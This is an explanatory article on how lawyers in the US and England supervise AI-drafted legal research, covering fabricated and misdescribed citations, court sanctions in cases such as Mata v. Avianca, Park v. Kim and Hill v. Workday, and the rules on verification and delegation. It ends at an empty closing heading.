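# Remote supervision of AI-generated legal work and the review of open questions of precedent

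## What is being supervised, and the rules that apply

Remote supervision of AI-generated legal work means that a lawyer in one office, firm or country oversees research and drafts that an AI system produced in another. Partners have long signed work done by juniors, but software now writes research memos as well as finding cases. A memo may cite a decision that no court gave, or cite a real decision for a point it does not support. Lawyers and courts disagree about how much checking a supervisor must do. The disagreement matters most where the law is unsettled, because an answer can mislead even when every case it cites is real. Most of the rules and evidence come from the United States and from England and Wales.

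### A memo on its way to court

Suppose a passenger hurt on an international flight sues the airline in a federal court in New York more than two years after landing. Under a treaty, the Montreal Convention, she had two years to sue. But the airline was in bankruptcy for part of that time, and in the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor. Did the halt also pause the two-year period?

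A junior lawyer in her firm's Chicago office puts the question to an AI research system, which returns a four-page memo with nine citations. She tidies the prose, adds the facts of the case and sends the memo to the partner in London who runs the matter. He finds the argument sound and approves it. A lawyer in the New York office, who may appear in that court, signs and files the brief based on the memo.

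Each hand-over loses information. The junior lawyer could see what she had asked and which passages the system had found. The partner sees only the finished text, and cannot tell which sentences the software wrote or which of the nine cases anyone opened. When the brief reaches the signer (the lawyer whose signature certifies its contents), two colleagues appear to have vouched for it, but possibly none of the three has read the cases.

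Even a shorter chain of supervision can fail. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer then asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

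### Precedent and the questions it leaves open

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court must follow (a binding precedent) or may follow (a persuasive one). The New York court in the example must follow the U.S. Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. It may follow the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but need not. In England and Wales, the High Court must follow the Court of Appeal, and both must follow the Supreme Court. Only a decision's holding, the point of law that the court decided, is binding, not the judge's other remarks. Lawyers use "authority" for any case, statute or rule that they cite to support a proposition.

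A question of precedent is open when existing decisions do not settle it. Lawyers meet five kinds of open question, which need different checks.

When a search finds no authority, the lawyer cannot yet tell whether no authority exists or the database is incomplete. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made fabricated citations notorious, had a research subscription with limited access to federal precedent, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

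A better search will not help when no court has decided the point. When Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the inventor in two British patent applications in 2018, no British court had ruled on whether a machine could be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that it could not.

An authority may also have lost its force because a later court overruled it, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the Court said that older rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* kept their force. A brief may therefore still be able to cite a case that relied on *Chevron*, though it can no longer cite *Chevron* itself for its rule.

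An authority that later courts have weakened but not overruled is harder to spot. *Bivens* (1971) let a man sue federal agents for damages over an unconstitutional search. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to extend that right to new situations and remarked that it would not create such a right today, but it did not overrule *Bivens*. An argument that relies on *Bivens* may well lose even though the citation is valid.

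Finally, courts may disagree with each other. By 2018 the federal appeals courts in New York and Chicago had held that the ban on sex discrimination at work covered sexual orientation, while the one in Atlanta had held that it did not. Until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2020, the right answer depended on where the client sued.

Software helps with some parts of this work more than others. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the non-profit Free Law Project, matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A look-up tool catches a case that does not exist. A citator, a research service that lists how later decisions have treated a case, catches one that a later court has overturned. Catching a misstated holding takes a careful reading of the case, and catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the matter.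 A citator needs a case to start from, so it is little help on a point that no court has decided.

### How the software arrives at an answer

These systems are built on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI* (Conley, 2025) contrasts language models, which compose new text, with the "extractive" software that lawyers have used for decades, which retrieves existing material from a collection.

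Most legal research products combine a search tool with a language model, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical design, the provider splits a library of court opinions into passages and computes for each a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a lawyer types a question, the software computes the same kind of list for the question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives the model both the passages and the question. The model then writes its answer one word at a time. Each word depends on the question, the retrieved passages, the answer so far, and the patterns the model learned in training.

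A chatbot generates a citation the same way it generates the rest of a sentence. Damien Charlotin, who compiles the database, explained in The Straits Times that a plausible citation is easy to produce because its parts always appear in the same order: two party names, a volume number, a page, a court and a year. Without retrieval, the chatbot has no other basis for the citation. Retrieval reduces the risk of a fabricated citation but doesn't eliminate it, because the retrieved passages influence the wording without dictating it.

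Misdescribed authorities, which are real cases cited for points they do not support, have a further cause. The search step finds text that resembles the question, but resemblance is a poor guide to whether a case supports the answer. For the airline question, it might return a passage on how bankruptcy affects some other deadline, or one in which the judge sets out the losing side's argument. The model can turn either into a confident sentence with a genuine citation. Ethics guidance calls such output "misgrounded", and Conley lists checking for it among a lawyer's duties. A passage also may not show that courts later set the decision aside. Hicks points to tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on such decisions.

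Training also encourages models to guess. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) takes up an argument by Kalai and colleagues that the usual scoring of models rewards guessing, because a model that always answers outscores one that admits it is unsure. One item from Demir's own test shows the effect. It quotes a court citing *In re Bernal*, with the description of that case's holding blanked out, and asks for the missing holding. Demir had replaced the true holding in the list of choices with a similar-sounding one from an unrelated case and added the option "none of these". All six text-generating models he tested chose the substitute. A lawyer with an open question is in much the same position, with several near answers and no right one, although a multiple-choice item is very different from a real brief.

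Specialized research tools are safer than general chatbots, but they still erred on 17 to 33 percent of queries in a study that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

The airline question above comes from *Mata*. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in 2019, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, who had handled Mata's case from the start, used ChatGPT to research the response. He was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at the same small firm, signed it without reading the cases it cited.

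Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find several of the cases. When Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies, Mata's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was attributed to the Eleventh Circuit, so it would not have bound a New York court even if it had been real. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He also dismissed the claim, holding that bankruptcy does not pause the Convention's two-year limit.

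Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, both major research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded its full text into their databases with working links. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer properly checking the citation could have found the case there.

Charlotin records ten fabricated cases in *Mata* and, less famously, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. When Demir drew on it in October 2026, it held 2,203 matters, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, about 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert,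 2026), published on 23 November, gives the newest total, 2,334.

Many filings both cite invented cases and misrepresent real ones. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases against the city of Cleveland and misrepresented seven real ones, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). She had also made false statements to the judge who asked where the cases came from.

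The quarterly numbers have begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. The counts should be read with caution, because the database relies partly on referrals and includes only errors that somebody noticed, and recent quarters may grow as more decisions come to light. Anyone who looks up an invented case can find that it doesn't exist, but detecting a misdescribed case requires reading it, so the count probably understates misdescribed cases more than invented ones.

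The numbers also cover people outside law firms. UNC Law Library put the American share of people representing themselves at about 60 percent in June 2026. Coverage outside the United States is thinner. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British count kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October. Charlotin's database had listed 59 for Britain earlier in the year.

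### The duties

Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata* under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in American federal courts. A lawyer must sign every paper that a represented party files. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports the legal arguments, or that there is a nonfrivolous case for extending, changing or reversing that law. A lawyer may therefore argue an open question either way. If the certification is false, the court can sanction the lawyer and must ordinarily hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible. Conley thinks the rule catches blind reliance on invented cases but is too blunt for subtler failures, such as missing a better argument because the software did not offer it.

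Lawyers' duties to supervise come from professional ethics rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules, which bind lawyers only in the form their own state has adopted. Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" that its lawyers follow the ethics rules. The rule also requires a lawyer with direct authority over another lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Under the same rule, a supervising lawyer is responsible for someone else's violation if the supervisor orders it, knowingly ratifies it, or learns of it in time to limit the harm and fails to act.

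Model Rule 5.3 sets parallel duties for the work of people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) discusses how both supervision rules apply to generative AI.

Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct in England and Wales, solicitors who supervise others must do so effectively and "remain accountable for the work carried out through them". A separate code requires firms to have an effective system for supervising clients' matters. English procedure has no close equivalent of the Rule 11 certificate, because the statement of truth on a claim or defense covers the facts but not the law.

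In the example, the London partner is responsible for supervising the junior lawyer, the firm's managers for having sensible procedures, and the New York signer for the brief itself. Some American states are adding more specific wording. According to UNC Law Library, Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 so that filings must include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. Demir lists similar proposals in Texas and California. The general duties still depend on the words "reasonable" and "effective", which don't specify how many of the nine cases the London partner should open.

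Lawyers and courts have given three answers about what supervision requires. The first is that a responsible lawyer must read every authority before it reaches a court. This fits the Sixth Circuit's statement in *United States v. Farris* (2026), quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, that attorneys must "verify the citations and propositions they submit to courts". The second is that supervising lawyers have met their duty once the firm has reasonable measures, such as training and a checking procedure, and ensures that people follow them. The third is that people should review only what the system flags as doubtful, because careful attention is scarce and is most useful there.

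## The view that a responsible lawyer must read every authority

The New York lawyer who signs the airline brief must read the nine cases. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a binding decision, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

Jae Lee represented Minhye Park in that appeal. Her reply brief cited only two court decisions. The judges could not find one of them and ordered her to send a copy, which she said she could not do. She had wanted a case that used the minimum wage to compensate an injured worker with no earnings records for the previous year. She thought the point was uncontroversial, but she searched for a long time and found nothing. She then asked ChatGPT, which she said had earlier helped her find a key for antique furniture, and it produced a nonexistent decision, *Matter of Bourguignon*.

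Lee had learned from her fruitless search that the point might be open. Rule 11 would have let her make a nonfrivolous argument for new law without a supporting case. The invented case made an open question look settled.

The court reasoned that a lawyer cannot honestly sign the Rule 11 certificate without knowing what the cited decisions hold, so she must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities". The judges could think of no other way to meet the rule. They also thought a licensed lawyer did not need a special rule on AI to know that her filings must be accurate. They referred Lee to the court's Grievance Panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, in Korean if necessary.

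Lee had not read the case, so the court did not have to decide what should happen to a lawyer who reads only seven of the nine cases they cite. But it described reading as the least that Rule 11 requires, so reading only a sample would probably not satisfy the rule.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal stated the duty more bluntly. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his own briefs, then filed them without checking what it had added. The court fined him $10,000 and published its opinion as a warning. It said that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or any other source. That rule also covers citations taken from a Chicago colleague's memo. Torkzadeh (2025), in *AI, ethics, and the lawyer's duty*, took the decision to mean that lawyers remain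 accountable for every word they file. But *Noland* places the duty on the attorney responsible for submitting the paper, so it covers the New York signer more clearly than the London partner.

English judges reached a similar position without a Rule 11. The High Court has an inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court, known as the *Hamid* jurisdiction after a 2012 immigration case. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court, a panel of High Court judges, used this power to deal with two sets of false citations together. The barrister in the Haringey case argued that her legal principles were sound and supported by other cases, so only her citations were wrong. The judges replied that she could have checked her cases on the National Archives' website or in the library of her Inn of Court, the barristers' society she belonged to.

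In the other case, against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research. The court held that a lawyer may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of citations. According to the law firm CMS, the duty applies equally to lawyers who rely on the work of trainees or paralegals. The judges also told the profession's leaders to ensure that everyone providing legal services in England and Wales understands these duties, "whenever and wherever they were qualified to do so" (quoted in Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence*).

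A lawyer also cannot leave the checking to the software. In *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, considered the conduct of Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, a barrister who had cited an invented case called *Y (China)*. The case may have helped his client get permission to appeal. At the hearing of the appeal, a judge pointed out that the citation belonged to a different case. The panel gave Rahman a copy of *Ayinde* and told him to consider his position over lunch. He asked ChatGPT during the break, then told the panel that the citation was correct and named the three judges who had supposedly decided the case. The tribunal referred him to his regulator.

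### *Hill v. Workday*: the partner who had not read the letter

These decisions mostly concern the person who wrote or presented the filing, but *Hill v. Workday* concerns a supervisor who did neither. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called the case apparently rare because the judge punished him mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

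Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at Workday, had sued the company for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides sent the judge a joint letter about a discovery dispute, a disagreement over what information one side must give the other before trial. Katherine Cervantes signed for Hill. The signature block also named Lenden Webb, who owned her firm and supervised her.

Cervantes had drafted her part with CoCounsel, an AI research tool from Westlaw that her firm had recently obtained and was using for the first time. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's first order in *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2025), she told a paralegal to review the citations and did not check them herself. The letter cited *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*. A Kentucky federal court had decided a case of that name, but the letter gave the wrong docket number, Westlaw number, court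 and date. It also misrepresented the holding of a real Texas case.

Cervantes first suggested that Westlaw's copying tool had malfunctioned, and later that something had gone wrong when she pasted the text. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang found it improbable that a copying error would corrupt every part of a citation. He thought the citation looked like an AI invention, but he did not need to decide, because someone should have checked it wherever it came from. He admonished Cervantes publicly and ordered her to take four hours of training. He did not fine her, partly because she was fairly junior, had responded the same day and had accepted the blame.

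Webb had neither read the letter nor supervised her use of CoCounsel. He had seen the vendor's warning about accuracy, but said a sales representative had assured him there was "no way" the tool could hallucinate. When Kang ordered both lawyers to explain themselves, Webb assumed the order was not meant for him because he had done none of the research or drafting. He sent Cervantes to the hearing and took a deposition in Fresno instead. He filed his first explanation in October 2025, after two further orders.

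Kang could not use Rule 11 against Cervantes. Rule 11(d) excludes discovery motions because its drafters expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct there, but those rules do not let a judge punish a false statement of law. Kang agreed with an Alabama federal court that the gap was probably unintended and that judges could not close it. He explained all this in his 2025 order but still listed Rule 11(b) among the rules Cervantes had broken.

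In *Hill v. Workday, Inc* (2026), the same court's order of 28 April, Kang relied on two other powers. One was the court's inherent authority to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. The other came from its local rules, which require those lawyers to meet California's professional standards, including the state's version of Rule 5.1 on supervision. He could therefore enforce an ethical duty of supervision himself, without waiting for the State Bar.

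Kang wrote that anyone who supervises another lawyer should, at minimum, "read and understand the content of all pleadings" and "check citations" for accuracy. He said that no lawyer can delegate the duty to check a filing to other lawyers or to technology. He cited a 1986 appeal decision which held that a signer cannot leave the inquiry to "forwarding co-counsel", meaning the lawyer who passed on the case. He also relied on *Mattox*, an Oklahoma decision that faulted supervisors who had neither drafted nor signed the papers.

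He ordered Webb to pay $1,001 from his own pocket. California lawyers must generally report court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which may explain the amount. Webb also had to take four hours of live training, half of it on supervising junior staff, and send the orders and his own explanations to every lawyer and paralegal in the firm.

By then Webb had flown ten staff to a legal technology conference, set up weekly training sessions, and brought in software that checks citations. He said that his staff now read every cited case. Kang gave him credit for these changes but noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb, whose name was on the paper, had described no new procedure for checking citations himself.

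The order is a magistrate judge's ruling, so it does not bind other courts, and Rule 5.1 requires only reasonable efforts. "Check citations" could mean opening each case or reading a colleague's verification table. Webb was also counsel of record, which the London partner in the airline example is not. But Kang's minimum applies to any "supervising lawyer", and he did not distinguish between lawyers by where they work. Webb practiced in Fresno and the court sat in San Francisco, but nobody suggested that the distance reduced his duty.

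### *UK and Munir*: supervision on paper

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a judgment dated November 2025, the Upper Tribunal decided two cases together, *UK* and *Munir*, and looked more closely at how a firm had supervised its work.

In *UK*, the immigration adviser Tahir Mohammed had drafted an appeal himself and cited a case called *Horleston*, which does not exist. His best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by mistake. The judges tried the search themselves and, by rewording the question slightly, got several different panels of real Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided the case. Mohammed had already reported himself to his regulators, so the tribunal did not refer him.

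*Munir* began when the Home Office refused a Pakistani student further permission to stay. Her solicitors, City Law Practice, filed a claim for judicial review with twenty pages of legal argument. Judge Blundell could not match four of the cited authorities to any real case with the same citation. He recognized the name of one because he had decided the real case, but the argument named the wrong court and cited the case for a point he had not decided.

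Nobody had signed the argument, so he ordered the firm's compliance officer, Zubair Rasheed, to name its author. Rasheed was also the solicitor named beside the statement of truth on the claim form. Rasheed replied that Waheed Malik, a part-time trainee, had written the argument under his supervision. Under questioning, he instead called Malik a "very junior caseworker", and eventually said that Malik was his brother. Malik had taken a law diploma fifteen or twenty years earlier, had practiced in Pakistan, and was also working in legal compliance for a group of care homes.

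Rasheed had not checked the argument before the firm filed it. He said his mother's illness had distracted him, but his medical evidence concerned August, and the firm had filed the claim in June. Another member of staff, whom he could not identify, had completed the claim form and signed it in his name.

He told the judges that a spreadsheet recorded who worked on each case. They adjourned so that he could get it from his office, and he handed up his laptop, but the spreadsheet had no entry for Munir. He first said that the firm deleted entries six months after a case closed, then that it might be four. When pressed for a date, he settled on March, which was three months before the firm filed the claim.

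The missing record mattered for other clients too, because Rasheed could not say whether his brother had worked on two, three or four other cases. He blamed some of the errors on an old template, which might have spread them to other files, but he had deleted it and could not say what kind of document it was. He also said that staff had no way to use AI at the firm, but the judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. They referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority despite his fifteen years of practice with a clean record.

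The tribunal described *Munir* as mainly a case about supervision. It did not matter whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the false citations, because the qualified lawyer running the case had to make sure somebody checked them. The judges added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help a junior lawyer develop.

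That reason works well for Malik but less well for software, which has no career to develop. A better reason for the London partner might be that the people after him rely on his approval. The New York signer may check the brief less carefully because the partner has approved it. But a drafter who opened none of the cases knows it, while her supervisor may honestly believe that she opened them. The tribunal said only that the supervisor is "likely" to be more culpable, which allows for such cases.

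The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review. The lawyer who signs the statement of truth must now confirm that every cited authority exists, that a reader can find it using the citation given, and that it supports the proposition the lawyer cites it for. Only the last of these requires anyone to read the case. A lawyer who signs when the authorities are false should ordinarily expect to be referred to a regulator.

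The new wording brings this tribunal closer to the American certificate, but it does not require a lawyer to confirm that the case is still good law. A lawyer could truthfully make all three confirmations about a decision that a higher court had since overruled.

### Proposals to write the duty into rules

Some American judges ask for something similar. One judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, where the airline brief would be filed, has lawyers certify that they have verified all cited sources for accuracy.

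California may put the duty into statute. SB 574, which the state Senate passed in January 2026, would in effect enact the sentence from *Noland* by barring citations that the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified. A separate proposal would change the state's professional rule on candor to courts. The current rule forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" misstate the law or misquote a decision, so a lawyer who never opened the case has an obvious defense. Under the proposed rule, the duty of candor would include checking that authorities exist and that the lawyer has described them accurately.

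Texas gave preliminary approval to its own amendments in June 2026, but the text can still change before final adoption. Demir surveyed such rules in October 2026 and still listed the Texas and California measures as proposals.

Written rules would add little to what *Park* and *Noland* already require. But they would make the duty easier to enforce, because a judge could point to a specific false confirmation instead of arguing about what was "reasonable".

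### Whether reading everything cancels the time saved

The main practical objection is the work that checking requires. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more efficiently AI produces legal work, the greater the need to verify the results by hand. Lawyers have a paramount duty not to mislead the court, and they cannot see how the software reached its answer. Yuvaraj thinks the net value of using AI will often be negligible after accounting for the checking.

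Two randomized trials have measured how much time lawyers might save with AI, before subtracting the time spent reading authorities. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2023) had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without the language model GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning, Barry and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer tools on six tasks. One was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real sources, and the other was o1-preview, a general reasoning model. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by roughly 34 to 140 percent. If quality had stayed the same, the students would have finished those tasks in about 25 to 58 percent less time. Students using o1-preview produced some hallucinations,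 while those using Vincent AI produced about as many as students with no AI.

These results count against the strongest form of the paradox but do not refute it. The participants were students doing exercises, and none had to certify anything to a court. Newer models probably draft even faster, but they do not shorten the time a person needs to read a judgment.

Whether checking cancels out the time AI saves depends on who would have read the cases before AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the airline memo would take the junior lawyer ten hours without software: three to find the nine cases, three to read them and four to write the memo. If software cuts the finding and writing from seven hours to two, and she still reads every case, the memo takes five hours instead of ten.

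If the London partner and the New York signer each spend three hours reading the same nine cases, the total is eleven hours. If both used to rely on the junior lawyer's reading, the firm now spends an hour more than it did without AI, and Yuvaraj is right. If both had always read the cases, the old total was sixteen hours, and the firm still saves five.

Supporters of the strict view reply that signers should have been reading the cases all along. *Park* treated the duty as an old one, and Kang cited decisions from the 1980s. On this account, AI has exposed lawyers who were already neglecting that duty. The reply is convincing for the signer but weaker for each additional supervisor, because firms have long relied on one careful reader, and *Noland* requires no more than that.

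These sums leave out another benefit of reading: a lawyer who has read the nine cases can answer a judge's questions about them, and can notice when a passage supporting the client comes from the losing side's argument. When the judges asked Rahman to take them to the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*, he could not, nor could he do so for the real case he offered instead.

Even so, she knows only the cases on the list. The airline memo could cite nine genuine decisions, describe each one accurately, and leave out a tenth that was decided the other way.

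## The view that reasonable firm-wide measures are enough

Somebody has to run a second search to find the missing tenth case, because the nine on the list may not mention it. A firm can make that search routine, along with training, a list of approved tools and a rule about who checks what. Regulators in the United States and in England and Wales describe supervision largely as putting such measures in place and making sure people follow them. On their account, a supervisor who does this need not repeat all the work.

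One argument for this standard is that a partner who rereads everything a junior lawyer read saves no time by delegating, and the client may pay for the reading twice. The supervision rules cover contracts, letters and advice as well as briefs, and a partner in charge of twenty lawyers cannot open every authority they rely on. In *Do You Have a Minute?*, a June 2026 column for the Washington State Bar Association, Fucile cites the official comment on Rule 5.1, which allows the effort to vary between firms. In a small firm of experienced lawyers, informal supervision and periodic review "will ordinarily suffice". Large firms, and firms whose work often raises hard ethical problems, may need "more elaborate measures".

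### Matching the checks to the task

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied this approach to AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee's opinions are advisory, though courts and state bars often cite them. The committee said managers must set clear policies on the firm's use of generative AI, and supervisors must make sure lawyers and other staff get training in what the tools can and cannot do. For software from outside vendors, the committee drew on its 2008 advice about outsourcing, Formal Opinion 08-451.

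A lawyer who relies on the software's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found the summaries accurate.

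This works better for contracts than for citations. Suppose she checks 50 summaries at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 6 percent, because a tool with that error rate would produce 50 clean summaries nearly one time in twenty. In a review of 1,000 contracts, that would mean up to 60 faulty summaries, which a client might accept if the stakes were low. But if each of the nine citations in the airline brief independently had a 6 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one bad citation would be about 43 percent. To be similarly confident that the chance of a bad citation in the brief was below 1 percent, the firm would need roughly 2,700 tests without an error.

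The test set also has to resemble the work. Contracts from the same batch usually resemble each other, but a firm that has tested its research tool on settled questions has learned little about how the tool performs when no court has decided the point.

The committee did not extend the contract example to court papers. It said that before filing, lawyers must review the software's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. For the New York signer, this is close to the rule in *Park v. Kim* but goes a little further, because somebody must look for the tenth case, at least if it would bind the court. But the committee did not say that every supervisor must do this review. The disagreement with the strict view is therefore about the London partner, who neither signs the brief nor appears in court.

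State bars have also issued opinions. In January 2024, the Florida Bar told lawyers to review AI output much as they would a paralegal's work. Washington's bar issued its opinion in 2025.

### Whether specialist tools need less checking

The committee also thought that a tool built for legal work might need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's own experience gave her good reason to rely on it. Lenden Webb, the supervisor in *Hill v. Workday*, could not have used this argument, because his only reason to rely on the tool was a salesman's assurance.

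*Mercante v. Tarzia*, a decision of 2 October 2026 from the federal court in Brooklyn, shows that the argument for relying on firm-wide measures carries little weight once a lawyer files something. A video-game journalist had sued an online content creator for defamation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), the journalist's side noticed signs of AI use in several of the defendant's filings. One cited a nonexistent case, *A.M. v. City of New York*, for a point about motions for legal fees. The defendant's lawyer admitted using an AI tool to find cases without confirming that the citations and propositions were accurate.

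Judge Margo Brodie held that the lawyer had violated Rule 11. She quoted *Park* on the duty to read cited cases and treated the problem as one of professional responsibility, not technology. On that reasoning, a better product would not have excused him, because he would still have cited cases he had not read.

Brodie nevertheless imposed no penalty. The magistrate judge had chosen to warn the lawyer that further errors would bring sanctions, and she could overturn that choice only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary and must go no further than deterrence requires. Brodie added that she was not endorsing the lawyer's conduct and that the magistrate judge could well have punished his "egregious mis-citations". Reasonableness therefore affected the consequences for the lawyer but not his duty to read the cases.

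Some evidence, including the trial of Vincent AI by Schwarcz and colleagues, suggests that specialist tools deserve more trust than chatbots. But UNC Law Library cites high error rates for other legal products, and lawyers have run into trouble in court after using such products. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* lists a Texas case from November 2024 in which a lawyer wrote a brief with one AI tool and then checked it for errors with LexisAI, a legal product, which missed the invented cases. In a 2025 case in Washington, D.C., the judge suspected that CoCounsel had been used to prepare a brief with similar faults.

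A firm can reasonably let its lawyers check a well-tested legal tool's output lightly when they are learning an unfamiliar field or collecting ideas. The Texas lawyer's mistake was to rely on a second piece of software to check a court filing.

### Delegation to people: *Mazur*

Supervision also depends on who does the work. In England and Wales, a dispute over legal fees led the courts to decide how much a firm may delegate to staff who are not authorized to conduct litigation. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to conduct litigation without being entitled to do so.

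Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) sets out the facts. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Another firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, issued the claim through an online court service. Peter Middleton of Goldsmith Bowers signed the particulars of claim, the document that explains what the claimant wants and why. He had no practicing certificate, so Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

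In 2025 the High Court largely agreed with them. Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorized employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. Many firms had let unauthorized employees conduct litigation under supervision for years. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), a professional body whose members include many such employees, appealed although it had not been a party to the case.

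On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others*. Sir Colin Birss accepted CILEX's argument that solicitors had widely delegated such work before 2007, and held that Parliament had not intended to change this fundamentally, as Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur* explains. An unauthorized person may therefore carry out any task within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorized one, provided that the authorized person has "appropriate arrangements" for supervision and delegation, as quoted in Lester Aldridge's *Court of Appeal clarifies supervised delegation in the conduct of litigation*.

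"Appropriate" is about as flexible as "reasonable" in the American rules, but the arrangements must be real. LexisNexis (2026) highlighted Lady Justice Andrews's caution that someone commits an offense if an unauthorized person is actually running the case rather than acting on behalf of an authorized one. The courts have still not settled exactly what "conduct of litigation" means. No party is taking *Mazur* further, according to Coupland (2026), CILEX's chief executive, so the ruling stands.

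The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA (2026), published new supervision guidance on 12 June. It had previously told firms that unauthorized staff could only support the lawyers who conducted litigation. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the new guidance is 24 pages long, up from nine, and requires the authorized person to keep responsibility and to exercise appropriate direction, supervision and control. It covers how and when to delegate a task, and how a solicitor can show that she remained responsible. Local Government Lawyer's *SRA publishes revised supervision guidance after Mazur judgment* mentions six case studies, including one about a solicitor three years into practice who supervises a team of unauthorized people. The SRA's guidance adds no standards beyond existing legislation. CILEx Regulation's *New CRL guidance on the conduct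 of litigation and supervision* (2026), published two weeks earlier with input from the SRA, gives similar advice to legal executives.

*Mazur* supports the regulators' position on one important point, that a solicitor can delegate a whole task, including one the law reserves to authorized people, without redoing it. The case concerned an employee, not software, but the solicitor would be no less responsible if a program had prepared the particulars. Delegation like Zubair Rasheed's in *Munir*, with no check on the argument and no record of who had worked on it, falls short of the condition.

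### Supervision at a distance

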